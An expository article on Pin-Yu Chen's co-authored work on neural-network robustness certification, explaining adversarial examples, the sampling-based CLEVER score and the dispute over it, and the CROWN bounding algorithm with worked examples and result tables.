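# Pin-Yu Chen's work on robustness certification: the CLEVER score and CROWN

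## What it means to measure a network's robustness, and Chen's part in it

Research on robustness certification tries to prove how far an input to a neural network can change before the network's answer changes. Pin-Yu Chen, a computer scientist at IBM Research, co-wrote two early papers on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates that distance by sampling. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, an algorithm that proves a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The networks are mostly image classifiers, which take a picture as a long list of numbers, compute a score for each class, and answer with the class that scores highest.

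### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that very small additions to a network's input can greatly change its output. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that a model gives a different answer. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which shifted each number in a picture of a panda by 0.007. On the scale used by the classifier GoogLeNet, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The change is too small for a person to notice, but the classifier's answer went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

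To alter the panda picture, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering each number in it would increase the network's error, then moved every number in the harmful direction at once. Each change does almost nothing by itself, but the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by ε × m × n. A picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, enters a typical classifier as 150,528 numbers, so even a tiny ε can have a large total effect. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why a network can handle noise well and still fail against a deliberate change.

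### The size of an alteration

Describing a change as "small" requires a measure of size, called a perturbation norm, and researchers commonly use three. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the individual changes, ignoring their signs.

The choice of norm matters a good deal. Shifting all 150,528 numbers of a picture by 0.007 gives an l-infinity size of 0.007, an l2 size of about 2.7 and an l1 size of about 1,054. Changing a single number by 1 gives a size of 1 in all three norms. This second change is about 140 times as large as the first by the l-infinity norm, but less than half as large by the l2 norm. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) describe the smallest successful changes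 as faint and spread over the whole picture under l-infinity, concentrated on a few numbers or even one under l1, and somewhere between under l2.

Once a norm is chosen, robustness on a given input is measured by the minimum distortion, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any other answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, so its minimum distortion is at least as large. The minimum distortion is specific to one input and one model, so papers usually report an average over some test images. A larger value is better only up to a point. For some classifiers that Hein and Andriushchenko trained, the required change was so large that the altered image actually showed something else, in which case a different answer is correct.

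### Attacks, proofs and estimates

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion. If an alteration of size 1.1 changes the network's answer, the smallest one that does so is no larger than 1.1. It may be much smaller, because the attacker may have searched badly or not been looking for the smallest change. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method behind the panda picture was built for speed and does not look for the closest adversarial example.

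A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. Weng and colleagues ran two stronger attacks on the same seven-layer classifier of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the classifier's answers with alterations that averaged 1.5 in the l2 norm, while a repeated, small-step version of the panda method needed an average of 4.4. A developer who had run only the second attack would have believed the network about three times as robust as the first attack showed it to be. Neither attack is better in both norms, since in the l-infinity norm Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 0.455 and the other only 0.288.

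Defences tested only against known attacks have the same problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This improvement against the attack they used does not show how the network would fare against a different one. Weng and colleagues give this limitation as a main reason for wanting a measure that does not depend on any attack.

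A proof can give a lower bound on the minimum distortion. If one can show that no alteration smaller than 0.3 changes the network's answer, then 0.3 is a certified lower bound, or certificate. It holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, and Hein and Andriushchenko note that it also covers accidental changes, such as noise or a failing sensor. However, a certificate may be far below the true minimum distortion. With a certificate of 0.3, the true value could be 0.31 or 3, so a low certificate does not show that a network is fragile.

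An estimate obtained by sampling guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose the minimum distortion for some picture is 0.8, though nobody knows it. An attack that succeeds at 1.1 and a proof of safety up to 0.3 would show that the minimum lies between those two numbers. A sampling method might return 0.7, which is closer than either. But it could just as easily return 0.9, and a user who relied on it would then think the network safe against an alteration of 0.85 that can defeat it. The user cannot tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low. CLEVER estimates a lower bound in this way, and Zhang and colleagues, five of whom had also written the CLEVER paper, state that the bound is not certified.

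### Why not compute the minimum exactly?

Ideally, one would compute the minimum distortion exactly instead of bounding it. This is possible for small networks, but the neurons' activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied to their inputs, make it difficult. The most common is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If one knew which case applied to every ReLU, the network would reduce to a linear function and the problem would be easy. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

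Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, so exact verification can be expected to take impractically long in some cases. Their program, Reluplex, is much faster than trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints, and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input while it searches for a solution. It splits the problem into the two cases for that neuron only if repeated attempts to correct the inconsistency fail. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

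They applied it to networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs. To test robustness, they chose five inputs and checked whether any alteration up to a given size in the l-infinity norm could change the network's advice, trying five sizes for each input. Repeating the check at different sizes narrows the range in which the minimum distortion can lie, and for one input they located it between 0.025 and 0.05. Some checks took about a second, while the slowest took 14,560 seconds, a little over four hours, to establish that one input was safe up to size 0.1.

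Four hours might be acceptable for a safety-critical aircraft component. But these networks have only 5 inputs, while a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784, and the image classifiers widely used by 2017 were orders of magnitude larger still. Reluplex also used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, so its answers were not strictly guaranteed, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have kept building on the method, most recently in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which verifies convolutional networks, long the standard type for images. In 2018, though, researchers studying a large classifier still had to settle for less than an exact answer.

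### The Lipschitz guarantee

A simpler argument gives a lower bound without examining any cases. Let g be the margin, the model's output for its chosen class minus its output for a rival class. At the original input g is positive, and the rival can take over only where g has fallen to zero. Now suppose that everywhere within some radius R of the input, the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance. An alteration of size s can then lower the margin by at most L × s, so that

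margin after the alteration ≥ g − L × s.

The right-hand side is positive when s is less than g/L. So no change smaller than g/L can make the network choose that rival, provided the change also stays within the radius R for which L holds.

If g = 2 and L = 4, the guarantee is 2/4 = 0.5. An alteration of size 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 1.2, leaving at least 0.8. If L = 4 holds only out to a radius of 0.4, the guarantee stops at 0.4, because the margin might drop more steeply beyond that. With several rivals, one repeats the calculation for each and keeps the smallest result, which does not always come from the runner-up. For example, a rival that trails by 3 but whose margin can change at a rate of 10 gives only 0.3.

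The number L is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the margin can change within the chosen distance of the input. The gradient of the margin lists how strongly the margin responds to each number in the input, and L is the gradient's largest size anywhere within that distance. The measure of size depends on the norm used for the alteration. For l2 alterations, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. For l-infinity alterations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker who may change every number a little can add all the effects together, as happened with the panda. For l1 alterations, it is the largest of these absolute values.

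Underestimating L is more serious than overestimating it. If the true value is 4 and one uses 8, the guarantee shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 but remains true. If the true value is 8 and one uses 4, the calculation gives a guarantee of 0.5 when the argument supports only 0.25. A method therefore yields certificates only if it is guaranteed not to understate L.

Hein and Andriushchenko were the first to prove a local guarantee of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier bounded the rate of change layer by layer for all possible inputs at once. They observed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. A good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and steep at the borders between classes, so the borders alone determine a bound that must hold everywhere. A bound that only has to hold near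 the input avoids this problem. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds on L were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which makes the guarantees up to eight times larger.

Their proof adds up the gradient along the line from the original input to the altered one, and it requires the network's outputs to be smooth. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the theorem as they stated it doesn't cover the most widely used networks. Weng and colleagues gave a shorter proof that starts from the limit on the rate of change, essentially the argument above, and showed that the earlier theorem is a special case. They also extended the result to ReLU networks by using one-sided rates of change, which exist even at a corner.

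This was a useful tidying-up, but the main obstacle was still finding L. Hein and Andriushchenko could bound L for networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output), and reported that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers. CLEVER estimates L for deep networks from sampled gradients, while CROWN bounds the network's outputs directly.

### Chen and his co-authors

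Chen is third author on both papers, and neither method is Chen's alone. Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT and Huan Zhang, then at the University of California, Davis, contributed equally to the CLEVER paper, which they wrote with Chen, Jinfeng Yi, Dong Su, Yupeng Gao, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Luca Daniel. Zhang and Weng also contributed equally to the CROWN paper, which they wrote with Chen, Hsieh and Daniel. Zhang did that work during an internship at IBM Research.

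Chen received his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Michigan in 2016. His earlier publications include several on how communication networks and power grids withstand deliberate attack, and in 2022 he and Hsieh published a book on adversarial robustness. He is now a principal research scientist and manager at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, according to *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2026), the IEEE Signal Processing Society's announcement of a webinar he was to give that October.

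Chen had also worked on attacks. In 2017 he co-wrote EAD, which looks for alterations with a small l1 norm, and ZOO, which needs only a model's outputs. Weng and colleagues list EAD as the leading l1 attack of its time. This background probably explains some of his interest in a measure independent of any attack, since a stronger attack, including one of his own, could lower a network's measured robustness even though the network hadn't changed.

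## The CLEVER score: estimating robustness by sampling, and the dispute over it

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the guarantee g/L, the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, for networks too large for exact methods. The margin g comes directly from the network's output. L is harder to compute because it is the largest gradient size anywhere in a region with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Backpropagation quickly computes the gradient at any one point, so CLEVER estimates L from the gradients at a random sample of points.

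### The algorithm

To score one image against one rival class, Weng and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the image.
2. Compute the size of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima, and take that limit as the estimate of L.
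5. Divide the margin by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, report R.

They used R = 5 throughout. An untargeted score is the lowest score across all rival classes. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, both ImageNet classifiers. At that rate, 500 batches for one picture and one rival class take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, though 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

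Underestimating L is dangerous because it inflates the score. If sampling gives L = 2 when the true value is 4, the score doubles. The largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the largest in the whole ball, so any error in the sample maximum would be an underestimate. Step 4 tries to correct for this by extrapolating beyond the largest gradient observed.

The sample could also easily miss a small steep region near the image, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a digit image with 784 numbers, only about one part in 10^76 of a ball of radius 5 lies within distance 4 of the centre, so almost every sampled gradient comes from a point nearly 5 away. Carlini and Wagner's attack, by contrast, changed a digit classifier's answers by moving images an average distance of 1.5.

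### Extreme value theory and the Weibull fit

The extrapolation rests on the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of n independent draws and rescale it suitably as n grows. If its distribution approaches a limit that isn't concentrated on a single value, that limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. For the reverse Weibull, the probability that the maximum is at most y is

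exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards.

Here a is the upper end-point, while b and c set the curve's scale and shape. Gradient sizes near the image can't exceed L, so Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite end-point and treated a as L. They found a, b and c by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the observed maxima most probable.

However, the theorem does not justify this step for ReLU networks, for a reason found in the paper's appendix. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the case Theorem D.1 covers, each hidden neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into finitely many regions. The gradient is constant within each region, so its size can take only finitely many values.

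Suppose the steepest region fills a fraction p of the ball. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. For large n, the maximum therefore almost certainly equals L, so its distribution concentrates on one value, which is the case the theorem excludes. The same argument applies to deeper ReLU networks, since they are also linear within each of finitely many regions. A Weibull curve may still describe the maxima of 1,024 draws well, because so small a sample will rarely hit the steepest region of a large network, but this has to be tested by experiment.

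Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. Depending on the network, norm and target, between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed at the 5% significance level. This is weaker support than it looks, because a correctly calibrated test should reject about 5% of fits by chance even if every curve were right, and most networks had almost no rejections. The test was probably too lenient, as it tends to be when the same data are used to fit a curve and to test it. It also compares the curve with the observed maxima, while CLEVER uses the curve's end-point, which lies beyond them.

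### Tests against attacks

Chen and his co-authors compared CLEVER with two attacks on 11 networks: Carlini and Wagner's (CW) attack and I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Four networks classified MNIST's handwritten digits, four classified CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and three classified ImageNet photographs. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, one network used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities, and another used bounded ReLU, which caps each neuron's output.

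Both attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average l2 size of their perturbations for two target classes, the one with the lowest predicted probability and the one with the second highest.

| Network | CW, least likely | CLEVER, least likely | CW, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 2.575 | 1.409 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, seven layers | 2.377 | 1.257 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
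| MNIST, distilled | 2.644 | 1.532 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.349 | 3.312 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | 1.123 | 0.620 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR, seven layers | 0.836 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR, distilled | 2.065 | 0.347 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.407 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
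| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In most rows the score is below the attack's distortion, as a lower bound should be. It is also far more plausible than the estimate from an older extreme-value method by Wood and Zhang, which uses slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients. That method gave 9.9 for the seven-layer digit network with the least likely target, about four times the distortion at which CW succeeded.

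But in four of the table's comparisons, the average CLEVER score was higher than the average distortion found by an attack. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, so at least some of the scores behind those averages must be too high. For the digit network with bounded ReLU, the average score was also too high for random targets (2.565, against 1.923 for the attack).

The seven-layer digit network with bounded ReLU is the most worrying case. Adding bounded ReLU raised its least-likely score from 1.257 to 3.312, while the distortion the CW attack needed hardly changed, from 2.377 to 2.349. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that the defence worked. More likely, the score rose because bounded ReLU is flat above its ceiling as well as below zero, so many sampled points had small gradients. This network also had the lowest pass rate in the goodness-of-fit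 tests, and its score, unlike most of the others, changed noticeably with the number of batches.

Averages can also hide errors on individual images. On Inception-v3, CLEVER exceeded CW's l2 distortion for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it never did so for more than 4% of images. According to the paper, the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. Still, these percentages are minimums, because the attack may not have found the smallest adversarial distortion.

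In the l-infinity norm, no ImageNet score exceeded an attack's distortion, but the scores were much lower. For random targets, Inception-v3's average score was 0.002, while the average distortion for I-FGSM was 0.012. The CLEVER paper suggests that a stronger attack, not yet found, may explain such a gap. The gap may equally arise because g/L is conservative, since it assumes that the margin falls at its steepest possible rate all the way. For the same reason, CLEVER can underestimate L substantially and still return a score below the distortion of every known attack.

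### Goodfellow's objection

In April 2018 Ian Goodfellow, first author of the panda paper and then at Google Brain, argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER shares the main weakness of testing by attack. Many attacks follow the gradient, so they fail against gradient masking, which is any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without making the model robust. CLEVER also relies on gradients, so masking can make its score too high.

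His example adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The step rounds each number in the picture up to the nearest of 255 levels, which barely changes the picture and leaves the network about as easy to fool as before. But the step's graph is a staircase, flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it extremely robust.

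A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER was arguably never meant for it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ. Shrinking δ makes the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large, though still finite, and makes the chance of sampling a ramp arbitrarily small. A full CLEVER run on an ImageNet picture draws about 77 billion individual pixel values. With δ = 10^−15, the chance that any of them lands on a ramp is less than one in ten thousand.

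Goodfellow also argued that the theory cannot strictly apply on a digital computer, where rounding makes every function either constant or discontinuous. In practice, a sigmoid neuron's output levels off for large inputs and can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, so masking can occur unintentionally.

CLEVER gives no warning when any of this happens. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," and a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

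### The reply

Weng, Daniel and colleagues replied that October in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They make four points.

CLEVER uses the network's raw class scores, or logits, rather than the probabilities computed from them, so it avoids flattening at the output. This addresses defensive distillation, which masks gradients at the output, but not sigmoid neurons inside the network, which Goodfellow's argument also covers.

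CLEVER also samples many points around the image, so gradient masking confined to a small area is unlikely to distort its estimate, but the staircase masks gradients everywhere.

The reply addresses numerical precision by describing CLEVER as a white-box tool, for designers who know how their network processes its input. Backpropagation computes derivatives by formula rather than by comparing outputs at two nearby points, where rounding does the most damage. This is a good answer to the claim that CLEVER cannot work on a digital computer at all. But the reply treats Goodfellow's concern as one about black-box use, where only outputs are visible, even though his staircase also has a zero gradient under backpropagation.

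The main answer to the staircase problem is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced earlier that year to break defences. The picture goes through the rounding step as usual, but the gradient calculation treats that step as leaving the picture unchanged. CLEVER then records the gradient of the part of the network after that step, evaluated at the rounded picture.

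The authors tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images, skipping any that it misclassified. They used two transformations that mask gradients: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The average l2 scores were as follows.

| Target | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
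| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so with BPDA the transformations no longer made the network look more robust. This answers Goodfellow's example as long as the designer knows which layer masks the gradient and has a good substitute for it. In the experiment, the authors had added the layer themselves. If masking arises during training and is spread across the network's weights, there is no single layer to replace.

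BPDA also changes what the score measures. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel from level 31 to level 32 moves its rounded value from 0 to 32, so the network behind the rounding step receives a change 32 times as large as the one made to the picture. Even an exact value of L for that network would not guarantee anything about the whole system.

The reply says that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but it offers no way to detect a silent failure. It therefore does not refute Goodfellow's central point, which is consistent with the CROWN paper's own statement that CLEVER's bound is not certified.

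The reply also introduced a second-order version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. It uses the gradient's size b at the image itself and the largest curvature a within the ball, meaning the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. An alteration of size s then leaves a margin of at least

g − b × s − (a/2) × s².

The score is the s at which this reaches zero, again limited to R. With g = 2, b = 1 and a = 4, it is about 0.78. The gradient at the image can be computed directly, but the value of a must still be estimated by sampling, so this version is open to the same kind of error. On a seven-layer CIFAR network, it gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images with the runner-up target, but for only 24% with a random target. Both versions' average scores were all below CW's distortions.

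### Later checks of its accuracy

Comparing CLEVER with attacks tests the final score, but testing the estimate of L requires its true value. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, computed that value with mixed-integer programming, a search over continuous quantities and on-off choices. They trained 20 small networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and examined 20 l-infinity balls of radius 0.1 for each network.

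With the original 500 batches of 1,024 points, CLEVER's estimate of L was on average 37% too low, which makes the score about 1.6 times too large. Taking the largest gradient among 1,000 random points gave an estimate 42% too low, so half a million samples and a Weibull fit removed only a small part of the error. But on networks trained on artificial data with 10 inputs, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which makes the score too cautious.

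Jordan and Dimakis also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm (one that uses no random sampling) can approximate L for every ReLU network in the l1 or l-infinity norm. This holds even if the estimate is allowed to be off by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result, using a method that also accounts for rounding errors. On networks with one input and one hidden layer, CLEVER's estimates of L were on average only about 1% too low. But at one stage of training CLEVER returned about 127, when the true value was 2.45 and its estimates at all other stages were below 4. This error would have made the score about 50 times too small, which understates the network's robustness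 rather than overstating it. In a tiny region chosen to be difficult, CLEVER's estimate of L was 12.7% too low.

The two studies are compatible because half a million samples cover a line very well but a 784-dimensional ball very badly. The 37% figure is therefore the better guide to image classifiers. Rounding errors in Jordan and Dimakis's program are unlikely to explain that figure. Zhou and colleagues found that such errors could be severe in their specially chosen region, but on a digit classifier they were less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent.

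Later authors describe CLEVER in similar terms. In *LipBaB* (2021), Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan call it a heuristic. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan describe methods of this type as scalable and often tight in practice, but without formal certificates. "Often tight" seems generous given the 37% error on digit networks, though those networks are far smaller than the ones CLEVER was designed for.

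Exact computation can't settle how accurate CLEVER is on large networks. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports that Jordan and Dimakis's exact method can handle networks with tens of neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis thought it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. An attack on a network like Inception-v3 can prove that a particular score is too high, but a failed attack does not prove that the score is right.

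## CROWN: proving a bound for networks with general activation functions

CROWN computes a proven lower bound on the minimum distortion, whereas CLEVER only estimates one. Given a picture and a radius, CROWN constructs a linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball of that radius around the picture. A simple formula gives this function's minimum over the ball. If the minimum is positive, no change to the picture within the radius can make the network assign it to the rival class.

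CROWN builds on Fast-Lin, which Weng and others published earlier in 2018. Fast-Lin works only for ReLU networks and fixes in advance the straight lines that replace each ReLU. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to other activation functions and allowed a choice of lines.

### Two lines for each neuron

As the picture varies within the ball, a neuron's input y stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. On that range, CROWN needs one line above the activation function and one below it.

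ReLU has three cases. If l is zero or more, the neuron passes y on unchanged, so both lines are simply y. If u is zero or less, the output is always zero, and so are both lines. Neither case loses any accuracy. If the range extends to both sides of zero, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

upper line = u × (y − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is a × y, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin always sets a = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and a = 0 otherwise. This "adaptive" rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph.

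Tanh and sigmoid have S-shaped graphs, which bend upwards left of zero and downwards right of it. If the whole input range is positive, any tangent lies above the curve, and the chord joining the curve's two ends lies below it. If the whole range is negative, the tangent lies below the curve and the chord above it. When the range includes zero, the upper line runs from the left end of the curve to a point right of zero where it is tangent to the curve. The lower line runs from the right end to a tangent point left of zero. CROWN finds these points by binary search, and if one falls outside the range, it uses the chord instead. For tanh between −1 and 1, the lines are roughly 0.816y + 0.055 and 0.816y − 0.055. The same rules apply to arctan.

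### Working back to the input

The margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a linear function of the numbers entering that layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN collects the weights, checks their signs again, and repeats the replacement until only the input x remains. No replacement can raise the total, so the final function w·x + c lies below the margin throughout the ball.

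For a ball of radius ε around the original input x₀, the minimum of this function is

w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the size of w, measured for each norm in the same way as the gradient in the Lipschitz guarantee.

The lines depend on the limits l and u, so CROWN first computes these for every neuron. Starting from the first layer, it treats each neuron in turn as if it were the network's output. For m layers of n neurons, the whole computation takes O(m²n³) time, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by about four and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. Exact methods scale far worse, because their running time grows exponentially.

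These steps test a single radius. A larger radius widens the neurons' ranges and changes the bounding lines, so no direct formula gives the largest radius that passes. CROWN finds it by binary search, trying a larger radius after each success and a smaller one after each failure. As with CLEVER, the untargeted result is the smallest radius across all rival classes.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that replaces some of the lines with parabolas, which can follow a curve more closely. The final minimisation then has no simple formula, but gradient descent can solve it, usually in a few iterations, if one uses parabolas only on the side where they keep the problem convex.

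### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and the margin

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2.75.

The margin at the input (1, 0) is 2.75. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1, so that x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The number entering each neuron then lies between −1 and 3.

Plain interval arithmetic considers each neuron separately. The first outputs at least 0 and the second at most 3, so the margin is at least 0 − 3 + 2.75 = −0.25, which does not prove that the margin is positive. But the two extremes cannot occur together, because the second neuron outputs 3 only at (2, −1), where the first outputs 1.

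CROWN keeps track of this dependence. The first neuron has a positive weight and needs a lower line. Since 3 is larger than 1, the adaptive rule chooses slope 1, and the line is x₁ + x₂. The second neuron has a negative weight and needs the upper line, 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting both gives

margin ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.

The right-hand side is smallest at (0, −1), where it equals 0.25. This is positive, so CROWN certifies the input at radius 1.

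Fast-Lin would use slope 3/4 for the lower line. The x₁ terms then cancel, leaving 1.5x₂ + 2, whose minimum is 0.5. Fast-Lin therefore gives the better bound here. No other slope improves on it, although the true minimum of the margin is 0.75. Repeating the calculation at other radii shows how these differences affect the certificate.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Largest radius it certifies |
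|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| CROWN, adaptive slope | 0.25 | 1.083 |
| Fast-Lin slope | 0.5 | 1.227 |
| Exact calculation | 0.75 | 1.375 |

The adaptive rule does worse even though the area between its line and the ReLU's graph is only a third of Fast-Lin's (0.5 against 1.5). The area measures the gap over the whole range, but the bound depends on the gap at one point. At (0, −1), the line with slope 1 has the value −1 while the ReLU outputs 0. The adaptive rule is therefore a heuristic, and experiments are needed to tell whether it helps on real networks.

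### The 2018 results

It helped on the large networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, which were fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, four layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10. The table gives average certified lower bounds over 100 test images with random target classes. Fast-Lip, from the same paper as Fast-Lin, proves an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant, the quantity that CLEVER estimates by sampling.

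| Network and norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l1 | 0.728 | 1.576 | 1.882 |
| MNIST, l2 | 0.0649 | 0.1889 | 0.2281 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0.0924 | 0.8647 | 1.0907 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.00407 | 0.05937 | 0.07496 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

CROWN's bounds were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and took roughly twice as long to compute. They exceeded Fast-Lip's by a much wider margin, about 21-fold in the last row, partly because a Lipschitz guarantee assumes the steepest slope throughout the ball.

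These certificates are small. If pixel values span a range of 1, 0.00169 is about 0.43 of one step on the 255-step scale of an 8-bit image. Any change to such an image moves at least one value by a full step, so an l-infinity certificate of this size covers no 8-bit image except the original. The MNIST figure of 0.00997 is larger, about two and a half steps.

CROWN gave the largest bounds among the fast methods on networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact minimum distortion. Reluplex was orders of magnitude slower. CROWN's quadratic version was used only on two-layer networks.

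CROWN's main novelty was the range of activation functions it could handle. For three-layer MNIST networks, the average l-infinity certificates were 0.0258 with ReLU, 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0136 with arctan and 0.0118 with tanh. For six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, they were 0.00114 with ReLU and 0.00055 with both tanh and arctan. Zhang and colleagues left out the CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks because they were much less accurate. The tanh certificates may be lower because the bounding lines fit tanh less closely, so they don't prove that tanh networks are easier to attack.

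The CIFAR-10 networks in this test had over 10,000 neurons. On a single processor core, certifying one image against one target took 49 to 72 seconds with ReLU and 58 to 90 seconds with the other activation functions. Reluplex had taken hours for some checks on far smaller networks, though it was solving a harder problem.

### Convolutional networks and better slopes

The 2018 version of CROWN handled fully connected layers. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A convolutional layer can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but the resulting matrix is huge and mostly zeros. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) showed that the backward substitution can be done as a convolution, which avoids building the matrix. Chen was again the third author.

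CNN-Cert ran up to 11 times faster than CROWN and 17 times faster than Fast-Lin, with similar or better bounds. It also supplied linear bounds for max-pooling, batch normalisation and residual blocks. CROWN and Fast-Lin are both special cases of CNN-Cert.

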